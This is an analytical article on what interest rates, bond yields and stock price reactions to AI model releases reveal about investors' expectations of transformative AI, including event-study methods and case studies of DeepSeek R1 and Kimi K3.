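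With a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, and the same yearly odds afterward, the 30-year rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than without it. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away, as investors seemed to think, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. They leaned toward the first explanation because, by their rough estimate, a three-point error in long-term rates would leave $1 trillion to be made in US Treasury bonds alone, and they doubted that professional investors would overlook that much money.

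### How a small chance hides in a 30-year yield

Low rates are good evidence that investors didn't think transformative AI was likely to arrive soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a one-in-ten chance.

Suppose the real rate will be 2% if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and 10% if it is transformative, starting now in both cases. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $55.21 today in the ordinary world and only $5.73 in the transformative one. If the chance of transformation is 10%, the bond is worth

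0.9 × $55.21 + 0.1 × $5.73 = $50.26,

and a buyer at that price earns 2.3% a year. The 10% chance of an economic revolution has added 0.3 points to the yield. Averaging the two *rates* would have suggested 2.8%, but investors average the two values, and nearly all the bond's value comes from the world in which nothing much happens.

| Chance of 10% rates | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
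| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

Even a 10% chance that transformation would make the bond completely worthless would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield. A later start makes the effect smaller. If the high rates begin only after 15 years, a 10% chance of them raises the 30-year yield to 2.2% and a 50% chance raises it to 3.4%, while the 10-year yield doesn't change.

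The 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A change of 0.3 points would be very hard to detect among moves of that size. So the claim that investors rejected short timelines is right if it means they thought transformative AI was unlikely to arrive soon, but they could have taken the possibility seriously without noticeably changing yields.

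### Growth that leaves savers poor

The equation also assumes that people who buy bonds expect to share in the growth. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as stocks. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain nothing or see their work lose value, and people who expect to be poorer save more.

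Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They argued that the wealthy have more influence on asset prices, so rates would rise even if only an elite got rich, and that 30% growth couldn't happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The second argument is plausible for 30% growth but less so for 5% or 10%. The first is hard to reconcile with their own later paper, which finds that when people can't insure against losing their income, the rate depends on whichever household most wants to save. In an AI boom, that might be a household that expects to lose its main source of income rather than a wealthy one.

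Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that different kinds of economic growth affect saving differently. If growth means more of what people already have, an extra dollar becomes less useful. But if AI leads to a drug that adds 20 healthy years of life and costs $200,000, people who see it coming have a very good reason to save. The academic paper accepts that new goods could keep money valuable however rich people become, in which case faster growth wouldn't raise rates, though the risk of extinction still would.

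Low real rates therefore suggest only that bond buyers don't expect to die soon or to become much richer in ways that make money less useful to them.

### The rise since 2021

Real interest rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The yield was −0.4% at the start of 2022. In September, Roytburg said real rates had risen three to four percentage points since 2021.

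The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the rise in the 30-year yield to AI. About two of the roughly three percentage points came during 2022, and ChatGPT didn't launch until 30 November of that year. The yield rose a little over one point between the end of 2022 and March 2026.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked for the causes of the more lasting part of the rise. They used four models to estimate from bond prices the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long bonds. This expected rate rose by 1.16 points on average from its lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. The rest of the three-point rise in yields presumably reflects nearer-term rates and that extra return, though the maturities and dates don't match well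 enough for an exact split.

Government debt may explain between a quarter and two thirds of a percentage point of the rise in the expected rate. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in that rate during three-day windows around 52 pieces of budget news. The total was 0.23 percentage points, about a fifth of the rise, and could be due to chance. The ordinary 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.65 percentage points in the same windows.

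Halperin said in March that the rise in real interest rates was "probably because of monetary policy". That explanation fits 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly to fight inflation, better than 2026. In spring 2026 the Fed's policy rate was 3.50–3.75% and inflation was 3.8%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, so the short-term real rate was roughly zero. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the expected long-run rate fell by a total of 0.23 percentage points around Fed meetings.

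**Inflation risk** should matter less for TIPS than for ordinary bonds, since TIPS compensate holders for inflation. But it can still raise real yields if investors expect the Fed to respond with higher rates. A Reuters columnist blamed an oil shock from the Iran war for some of bond investors' nervousness in 2026, but thought AI spending was perhaps the bigger influence.

**AI investment.** Companies that borrow to build data centers compete with other borrowers for savings. Halperin attributes some of the rise in real rates to this spending, which is around 2% of GDP a year. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, but research on government borrowing offers a rough guide. Christensen and Rudebusch cite estimates that increasing the deficit by 1% of GDP raises long-term real rates by 0.01 to 0.25 percentage points. If AI investment draws on savings in the same way, it has added between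 0.02 and 0.5 points. If it reaches the $7.6 trillion over five years that Goldman Sachs expects, or nearly 5% of US GDP a year, the upper estimate would exceed one point.

None of these estimates comes close to explaining the whole rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. The expected rate also fell slightly around major AI model releases, which the next section covers. But they point out that investors may learn about AI gradually through earnings calls and rumors, which a study of release dates would miss.

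A rise in real interest rates caused by AI investment also wouldn't show that lenders expect an economic transformation. The managers who build the data centers may expect one, but their lenders only need to expect repayment.

What would the 2.75% yield imply if some of it did reflect expected transformation? Using the earlier example, in which transformative AI means 10% rates from now on, the answer depends almost entirely on what the yield would have been without AI:

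| Yield without AI | Implied chance of transformative AI |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 34% |
| 2.0% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 8% |
| 2.75% | 0% |

Economists can't estimate the normal real rate to within half a percentage point, so they can't tell which of these rows is right. Yields of 2.75% do show that bond investors aren't confident that growth of 10% or 30% is coming soon and will be widely shared. Halperin agrees that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. In a survey that Halperin helped to run, most respondents, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth, which is compatible with current yields.

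### A bet that pays out too late

The argument so far depends on the assumption that someone who understands AI will correct rates that are too low. That person would need a way to profit from doing so.

If an investor is sure that in 2035 AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that money hardly matters, the obvious bet is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price once other investors come to agree and yields rise. But if the others don't agree until 2035, the profit arrives when it is useless. Selling the bet to someone else in 2034 doesn't help, because the buyer would face the same problem a year later. Unlike a stock, which eventually pays someone real money, this bet gives its last holder nothing of value, so earlier holders have nothing of value to sell.

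Chow and colleagues discussed this objection in the original post, pointing out that the bet fails only if yields stay low until the end. That would require transformative AI to arrive suddenly and investors to ignore every warning sign. If AI progress is visible for a few years beforehand, yields should rise in time for the investor to enjoy the money.

At spring 2026 rates, betting against long-term bonds costs about 3% a year after inflation, or about 15% over five years, because the investor owes the bond's real yield and earns roughly nothing on the cash. If yields rose by three points, the long-term bond fund that Chow and colleagues suggest betting against would lose around 45% of its value. They give a figure of 60%, but they use a straight-line approximation, which overstates large losses. To break even on average, the investor therefore needs about a one-in-three chance that yields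 rise that much within five years, with time left to spend the winnings. Many people who expect transformative AI soon could reasonably think the chance is lower.

Chow and colleagues also reply that the investor can borrow and spend, which works even if nobody else ever comes to agree with them. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5. The loan stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

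This is right about what the investor should do, but the investor's extra spending does little to correct the interest rate. A trader who thinks a stock is mispriced can bet a whole fund on it, but one person can consume only so much, and banks limit how much they will lend for consumption. If a million people each spent an extra $200,000 a year because they expected the world to end, the total would be $200 billion, around a third of what companies are putting into AI data centers. A few thousand well-informed people would have no visible effect. So for the most extreme scenarios, the real rate reflects the views of the world's savers as a whole more than those of the best-informed traders, and its low level in 2023 was weaker evidence about AI than Chow and colleagues suggested.

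The objection is weaker in milder scenarios. After ten years of 10% growth, people would be about 2.6 times richer, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar would still be worth as much to them as 39 cents is today. An investor who foresaw this would have good reason to bet on higher rates and would survive to use the profits. That real rates aren't in double digits is therefore still decent evidence that informed investors don't confidently expect widely shared growth of this kind.

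The objection that money may be worthless by the time a bet pays off has even less force against stocks. Someone who correctly foresees demand for AI chips can buy shares in a chipmaker and profit as the revenue comes in, years before anything happens that could make money worthless. Andrews and Farboodi add that when two assets pay out on the same date, the chance that money will be worthless by then reduces both values in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect their relative value. An investor who expects the world to end in 2035 can therefore still usefully judge whether Nvidia is cheap relative to other stocks.

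## What prices do when new AI models are released

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret because nobody knows what rates would be without AI. Event studies avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how prices change over the few days or weeks around a model release. If bond yields or chip stocks reliably move when a lab releases a better model, investors must see some connection between AI and those assets.

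### How an event study works

To measure how a chipmaker's shares react to new AI models, a researcher starts by listing the release dates, ideally before looking at any prices. Choosing dates because the stock jumped on them would bias the result toward finding a jump.

The researcher then chooses a window around each release, such as from the day before to the day after. A short window includes little unrelated news, while a long one captures more trading by investors who learned about the model early or reacted late. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR, a group that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

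The researcher also has to estimate what the stock would have returned without the release, usually by measuring how it moved with the market in earlier months, so that the release can't affect the estimate. If the chipmaker's stock normally moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%, and the market rises 1% during the window, the expected return is 1.5%. If the stock actually rises 4%, the abnormal return is the remaining 2.5%.

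That 2.5% could easily be due to a broker's report or a rumor about tariffs, so she averages the abnormal returns across all the releases, which should mostly cancel out unrelated news. To see whether the average is larger than chance would produce, she can pick the same number of dates at random, calculate the average abnormal return around them, and repeat this thousands of times. If only 1% of these *placebo* sets give an average as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

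### How small a reaction can it detect?

If the chipmaker's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, the standard deviation over three days is 2.5% × √3, or 4.3%. Averaging over 30 releases divides this by √30, giving a standard error of 0.8%. The average reaction has to exceed about 1.6%, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance. A true average reaction of 1.6% would still be missed about half the time.

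The table gives the same threshold for other windows and for two quieter assets, assuming 30 releases whose windows don't overlap.

| Window | Stock, 2.5% a day | Stock index, 1% a day | Bond yield, 6 basis points a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2 basis points |
| 3 days | 1.6% | 0.6% | 4 basis points |
| 31 days | 5.1% | 2.0% | 12 basis points |
| 61 days | 7.1% | 2.9% | 17 basis points |

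AI news should often move prices much less than this. In the earlier example, news that raised the probability of a 20% jump in profits after year 15 by 5 percentage points justified a rise of about 0.65% in the stock price. Detecting a reaction of that size in three-day windows would take almost 180 releases. If an event study finds no reaction, investors may have ignored the news, or they may have responded correctly to news that justified a move of only half a percent.

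Researchers can detect a model release's effect on prices more easily by comparing groups of stocks. If they buy shares in hundreds of companies that AI should affect strongly and bet against hundreds that it should barely affect, most market-wide price movements and most movements specific to single companies cancel out.

### Stocks after ChatGPT and later releases

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how stock prices responded to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They estimated how much of each company's work consisted of tasks that generative AI could do, and sorted companies by that share. Over the next two weeks, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 5%. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between the top and bottom fifths at 4.8%, during a period when the overall market fell more than 4%, so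 a stock index alone would have shown no sign of good news.

The gap was larger among companies that owned a lot of data, and whether a company sold AI products didn't fully explain it. Eisfeldt and colleagues also looked at whether AI could do the core tasks of a company's jobs or only the supplementary ones. That comparison, together with the companies' later hiring and profits, suggested to them that investors expected AI to replace some labor and save the companies money.

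This is good evidence that some investors saw the connection quickly, though the overall reaction looks a little slow. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), another version of the study, reports an average gain of 0.44% a day for two weeks. If everyone had understood ChatGPT on the first day, most of the gain should have come then. But news of ChatGPT's popularity kept arriving during those two weeks, so the steady rise could also reflect prompt responses to new information. The gap widened again when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024).

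The main weakness is that ChatGPT's release is a single event. Studying thousands of companies doesn't provide thousands of independent observations, because the share prices of companies with similar workforces tend to rise and fall together. Anything else that favored businesses with many office workers in early December 2022 would have produced the same gap.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. They measured companies' exposure to AI using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. They calculated weekly growth in AI use, measured by text processed, money spent and number of users. They counted a company as exposed if its shares tended to rise in weeks when AI use grew unusually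 fast, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7% on average. Around 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was 1.0%. It makes sense that bigger news would cause a bigger reaction, though the size of the reaction depends heavily on what return one expects the stocks to have earned anyway:

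| What the expected return allows for | Average gap, 29 leading releases | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| The market | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| The market, company size and cheapness | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Those, plus profitability and investment | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Those, plus recent price trends | 0.9% | 1.8 |

A t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, so values below about 2 could easily be due to chance. The joint hypothesis problem arises here on a small scale. Over six days, a stock's ordinary expected return hardly matters, but the movements it shares with similar companies do, and researchers disagree about which of those to remove.

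The exposed companies also outperformed the least exposed when no major model came out. They did so by 0.60% a week over the whole sample and by 0.34% in weeks without a leading release. At 0.34% a week, they would have gained about 0.4% on the least exposed in six trading days even without a release, so the releases account for perhaps 1.3 of the 1.7 points.

The most exposed company in the S&P 500 index of large US companies was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps. The chipmaker AMD was among the most negatively exposed, and high-tech companies as a group had an exposure close to zero. The exposed companies therefore do not correspond closely to the AI industry. Borri and colleagues see this as a strength, because the measure identifies companies that AI affects in unexpected places. But they estimate each exposure from only 13 weekly returns, so some of the unexpected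 results are probably noise. The study supports the claim that AI releases change the relative prices of companies, but it is weaker evidence about which companies investors expect to benefit.

### Long-term yields fell around releases

Bond yields should react to AI only if investors think it will affect the whole economy. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

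Treasury yields fell after new AI models were released, although the equation in the previous section implies that good AI news should push yields up if AI raises expected growth or the fear of extinction. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for the six weeks after release that the study covers. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Christensen and Rudebusch, using their own estimate of the long-run real rate, also found a slight fall around model releases.

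Andrews and Farboodi used two windows, running from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. These are long, and 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap a great deal. Thirty windows of 31 days add up to 930 days, but the whole period contains only about 800 trading days. To deal with this, they treated each day's change in yields as a sum of contributions from all nearby releases:

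Δy(t) = Σ αⱼ × Nⱼ(t) + ε(t).

Δy(t) is the change in the yield on day t, and αⱼ is the average effect of a release on the day that comes j days after it (or before it, if j is negative). Nⱼ(t) is the number of releases for which day t falls j days after the release, and ε(t) is everything else. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total effect of a release. This method separates overlapping releases correctly only if they all have similar effects, which is doubtful when the list includes both GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

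Andrews and Farboodi also separated good AI news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including robotics tasks and a conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi call "faster", and later around the other 13, which they call "slower". The fall in yields was concentrated around the faster releases.

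They tested in two ways whether the results could be due to chance. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the history of yields forward and backward by up to 199 trading days, which allows for the possibility that one lab's release prompts another's. The second test leaves out releases after 7 July 2025, so it uses less data. The table shows the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities.

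| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is suggestive. The lowest p-value doubles to 0.078 when corrected for trying two windows, just missing the usual 0.05 standard. The evidence is fairly strong for the faster releases, with a corrected p-value of 0.014. Finding an effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a separate test addresses this by comparing yield changes with shifts in the Metaculus date. In the ±15-day windows, yields fell more when the date moved forward more, with a correlation of around 0.6 for long maturities. In the ±30-day windows, this relationship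 was indistinguishable from noise.

The result held up in several other checks. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could have lowered yields, but dropping any single release date made little difference. Dropping two or three could make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The fall around faster releases appeared in each part of the sample, from 2022–23 to 2025. At long maturities, it was also unusually large compared with placebo dates that Andrews and Farboodi drew from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

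The timing is puzzling, however, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Testers and employees know about models by then and rumors circulate, but it would be odd for such information to reach the market for 30-year government bonds before it reached AI stocks. Neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 showed a clear reaction in either group of releases. This is weak evidence that stocks did not react, because Andrews and Farboodi used the ±30-day window for them. By the earlier table, a stock with daily volatility of 2.5% would need an average move of about 7% to stand out.

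The combined effect of the releases is also hard to believe. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered long-term yields by ten basis points, together they would have lowered yields by three percentage points. Long-term real yields rose by about one point over roughly the same period, so other news would have to have raised them by about four. This is possible, since AI news also arrives between releases and may have had the opposite effect, but it seems more likely that part of the measured effect is temporary or due to chance.

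### Why would better AI lower yields?

If the effect is real, at least four explanations could account for it, and they disagree about whether investors welcomed the news.

Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the real interest rate investors expect for years more than a decade away fell by 0.098 percentage points per model release, compared with ordinary dates. In the standard equation, a fall of this size has two possible explanations. Each release may have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points, if γ is 2, or it may have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance that makes money useless, by 0.098 points.

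Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 percentage points of lost growth or a 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The first would wipe out most of the 2% growth people ordinarily expect. The second is possible only if investors initially put the chance at 2.93% a year or more, unless news between releases kept raising it. That is close to the Cotra forecast, which was missing from bond prices in 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. Investors apparently didn't believe that forecast to begin with, so it would be strange if they had gradually stopped believing it.

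Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence that less fear of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the fall in yields. A change in that fear should move the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date in the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but its effect should be stronger for more distant years, and they found almost no sign of that.

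A third explanation is that the gains from AI go to people who don't spend them or don't buy bonds. In Maresca's version, bond buyers expect to lose income to AI. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution, the extra return on stocks over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20% in this model. Because investors then discount stock profits much more heavily, faster growth needn't raise stock prices, and the lack of a clear stock reaction isn't evidence against the model.

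In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) argues that AI shifts income toward wealthy owners of capital, who save a large share of it, and that the growing supply of savings lowers the interest rate over time. According to a revised summary of the paper, optimism raises investment and pushes the real rate up while the economy is still building its AI capital, and the rate is lower only after the capital is in place. If this explained the reaction to new models, yields on short inflation-protected bonds should have risen, or at least fallen less than yields on long ones. Around the faster releases, short yields fell the most. This counts against his account of these weeks, though the explanation may still be right about the long run.

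The last explanation concerns the government's ability to pay. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, just as slower growth cuts spending by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of government debt and lower ordinary yields by around 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in.

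An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. On Kung and colleagues' numbers, expected growth would have to *rise* by only about 0.01 percentage points to produce this fall. In the standard model, a similar fall in yields implies a drop in expected growth of about 0.05 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors came to see government debt as safer. Five-year yields fell, but the price of five-year insurance against a US default didn't change in any consistent way. This is some evidence against the idea, but it isn't decisive, because Kung and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come through lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long bonds, and default insurance covers neither. A harder problem is that bonds never pay more than they promise,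 so once investors regard the promise as safe, better government finances can't lower the yield further. For a tenth of a point of growth to lower yields by seventy basis points, investors would have to see a lot of risk in Treasury bonds today.

The yield data can't show which explanation is right, because each was built to produce the same fall in yields or can easily produce it. The explanations differ on things nobody observes directly, such as how much bond buyers expect to spend in 2040 or who they think will own the profits from AI. Stock prices might help in principle, since lower growth hurts most companies and richer capital owners usually benefit them, but the stock reactions are too noisy.

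None of the explanations easily accounts for the slower releases either. If good AI news lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but yields didn't rise after these releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases weren't disappointing. Forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 dates, compared with 1.3 around the faster ones. But that probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could barely rise further. The averages therefore come almost entirely from the first year of the sample and offer little evidence about the 23 releases in 2024 and 2025.

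### The opposite reaction to open-weight models

Almost all of those 30 releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Other labs publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run the models. If yields respond to AI progress, they should move in the same direction after both kinds of release.

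Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases from late 2022 to August 2025. By 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points, which agrees with Andrews and Farboodi. After an open-weight release, it had risen by 11 to 15. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 after open-weight ones. When all 47 releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

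The rise after open-weight releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and some of Björkegren's checks couldn't distinguish it from the general trend. The difference between the two kinds, 27 to 30 basis points, is better supported. Björkegren also divided the releases by the model's quality, its distance from the best model of the day, and changes in the Metaculus forecast, and divided the open-weight ones by whether a Chinese lab made them. None of these divisions explained the pattern. Testing five divisions makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance, but the probability of the open-closed difference arising by chance is below 1%, and multiplying it by five to correct for this still leaves it below 5%.

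This makes it harder to believe that yields track the overall pace of AI, because Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts on average around open and closed releases, and the underlying technology is much the same. But who benefits may differ. A better closed model brings money to a few labs and their investors, while an open-weight model can be cheaper and lets many companies build their own systems, for which they may need to borrow. Closed releases may therefore lower rates by concentrating the gains among big savers, while open ones raise rates by spreading the gains and encouraging investment. This fits Maresca's explanation better than the other three, but it is easy to find an explanation for a pattern after seeing it. Björkegren also acknowledges that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news.

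The two bond studies disagree about whether the Metaculus forecast matters. Their samples may explain this, since Björkegren's main test combined open and closed releases, whose opposite effects would tend to hide the forecast's role. Among closed releases alone, Björkegren's estimates show a larger fall when the forecast moved closer, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open-weight, they found the same general pattern, but the evidence was weaker. Some of these effects may well shrink as many more releases are tested.

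### Reactions don't reveal beliefs

Event studies provide good evidence that investors responded to AI news and that the news helped some companies more than others. The 5% gap after ChatGPT's release suggests that some investors were considering which jobs AI could do. The movements in bond yields are more doubtful, but if they are real, at least some bond investors think AI matters to the whole economy.

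Neither a single price change nor an event study shows how much AI progress investors expect. For example, shares of the chip company from the first section will be worth either $200 or $50. If a release raises investors' estimate of the chance of success from 60% to 62%, the shares gain 2.1%. If it raises the estimate from 10% to 11%, they gain 2.3%. The difference between these gains is too small to detect in an event study with 30 releases.

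The study also cannot show whether investors reacted by the right amount. If the release should have raised the chance from 60% to 70%, the price should have risen by 10.7%. A rise of 2.1% would be only about a fifth of that, but the study would still record a positive reaction.

A stock that rises on average when AI models are released doesn't necessarily mean that investors underrate AI. If everyone knew the release dates in advance, an average gain would suggest bias, because good and bad surprises should cancel when investors' expectations are right on average. But labs often release models with little warning, so the timing is part of the news. Suppose that on any given day there is a 5% chance of a release, which would raise the stock by 1.9%. On days without a release, the stock slips 0.1% because the release hasn't come yet. The average change across all days is zero, so investors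 have made no systematic mistake, even though the stock rises after every release.

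## How stocks reacted to particular pieces of AI news

An average over thirty releases can show that investors reacted to AI news, but not whether they reacted correctly. Taking one piece of news at a time helps to judge that, by comparing what investors seem to have believed with what happened afterward. The episodes below are famous because prices moved a lot, so they don't show the size of a typical reaction.

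### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Training GPT-4 cost $79 million, according to an outside estimate.

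Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after the release of DeepSeek R1 raised the possibility that labs could train good models cheaply and might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that an index of chip stocks fell 9.1% the same day and the S&P 500 only 1.5%. Meta and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, rose slightly. Investors were evidently distinguishing between companies that sell computing power and companies that pay for it, although Microsoft and Alphabet also pay for a lot of it and their shares fell.

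The market reacted slowly. US exchanges were open for four full days between R1's release and the Monday of the crash, and DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure even earlier, on 27 December, in a report on the underlying model. Taboga attributes the delay to figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses, which circulated only later that week. Investors had some reason to wait for this new information, because the evidence for DeepSeek's cost claims came mostly from the company itself. But confirmation of a month-old figure seems too small a piece of news to explain a 17% fall.

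The feared drop in demand for chips didn't happen. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper AI seems to have led people to use much more of it. On the OpenRouter service, weekly use grew about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. The closed models of the four leading US labs processed almost 40 times as much text, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

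Investors may have been rational to sell even though demand for chips kept booming. Suppose Nvidia would be worth $150 a share if the boom continued and $50 if demand slumped. Investors who saw a 10% chance of a slump would pay $140. A 17% fall, to about $116, would mean they had raised that chance to 34%. They would still have considered a boom about twice as likely as a slump. Showing that 34% was too high would require many similar scares, with slumps following clearly fewer than a third of them.

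A better criticism is that some investors who sold Nvidia may have ignored an effect economists have known about since the 19th century. When people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it in total, as William Stanley Jevons argued about coal in 1865. Anyone who sold only because each answer would need less computing failed to consider that people might request many more answers. Nobody can tell from the price how many sellers made this mistake and how many had considered the effect and were still worried.

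### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, so a Chinese model was again close to the best available, but it was not especially cheap. Running the index's tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and almost four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5, which was slightly less capable.

Prices moved at once this time, and the overall US market fell by about as much as it had after R1. The losses fell on different companies:

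| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Chip stock index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

Before K3, the Chinese lab Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only leading open-weight model that accepted both images and video. Both companies depend on selling models. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved. Taboga therefore interprets R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could supply a top model at the going price.

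That interpretation fits the pattern of losses well, but it was made after the stocks had fallen, and Taboga warns against treating these figures as the effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also marking down chip stocks in general, and the war between the US and Iran was escalating again. The true effect of K3 could be larger than the table suggests if good news elsewhere offset part of it. The warning applies most to the market indices and Nvidia, since a war doesn't explain why Zhipu would fall 35% while Tencent fell 1.3%.

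There is little evidence on whether Zhipu's investors were right. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, and Anthropic released a model that overtook K3. Both facts suggest that K3 was a smaller threat to the US labs than its test scores implied. They are much less informative about Zhipu, which had lost its main selling point of having the best open-weight model.

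### Anthropic's plug-ins and the software sell-off

Investors began to question whether customers would still need software companies, which had earlier seemed likely to benefit from AI. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic launched plug-ins that let its office assistant, Claude Cowork, automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. The following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%. Its competitor RELX fell 14%, the financial data company FactSet 10.5% and LegalZoom 19.7%.

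These companies sell roughly what the plug-ins were meant to do, so investors were not selling at random. But the plug-ins had been public since Friday, and Monday was a normal trading day. The slide had also begun before the launch, so the launch may have made it worse but can't have started it. The Edge Singapore reports that a fund holding US software stocks fell 4.6% that Tuesday, its sixth daily loss in a row, after losing 15% in January. That streak began on 27 January, three days before the plug-ins were released.

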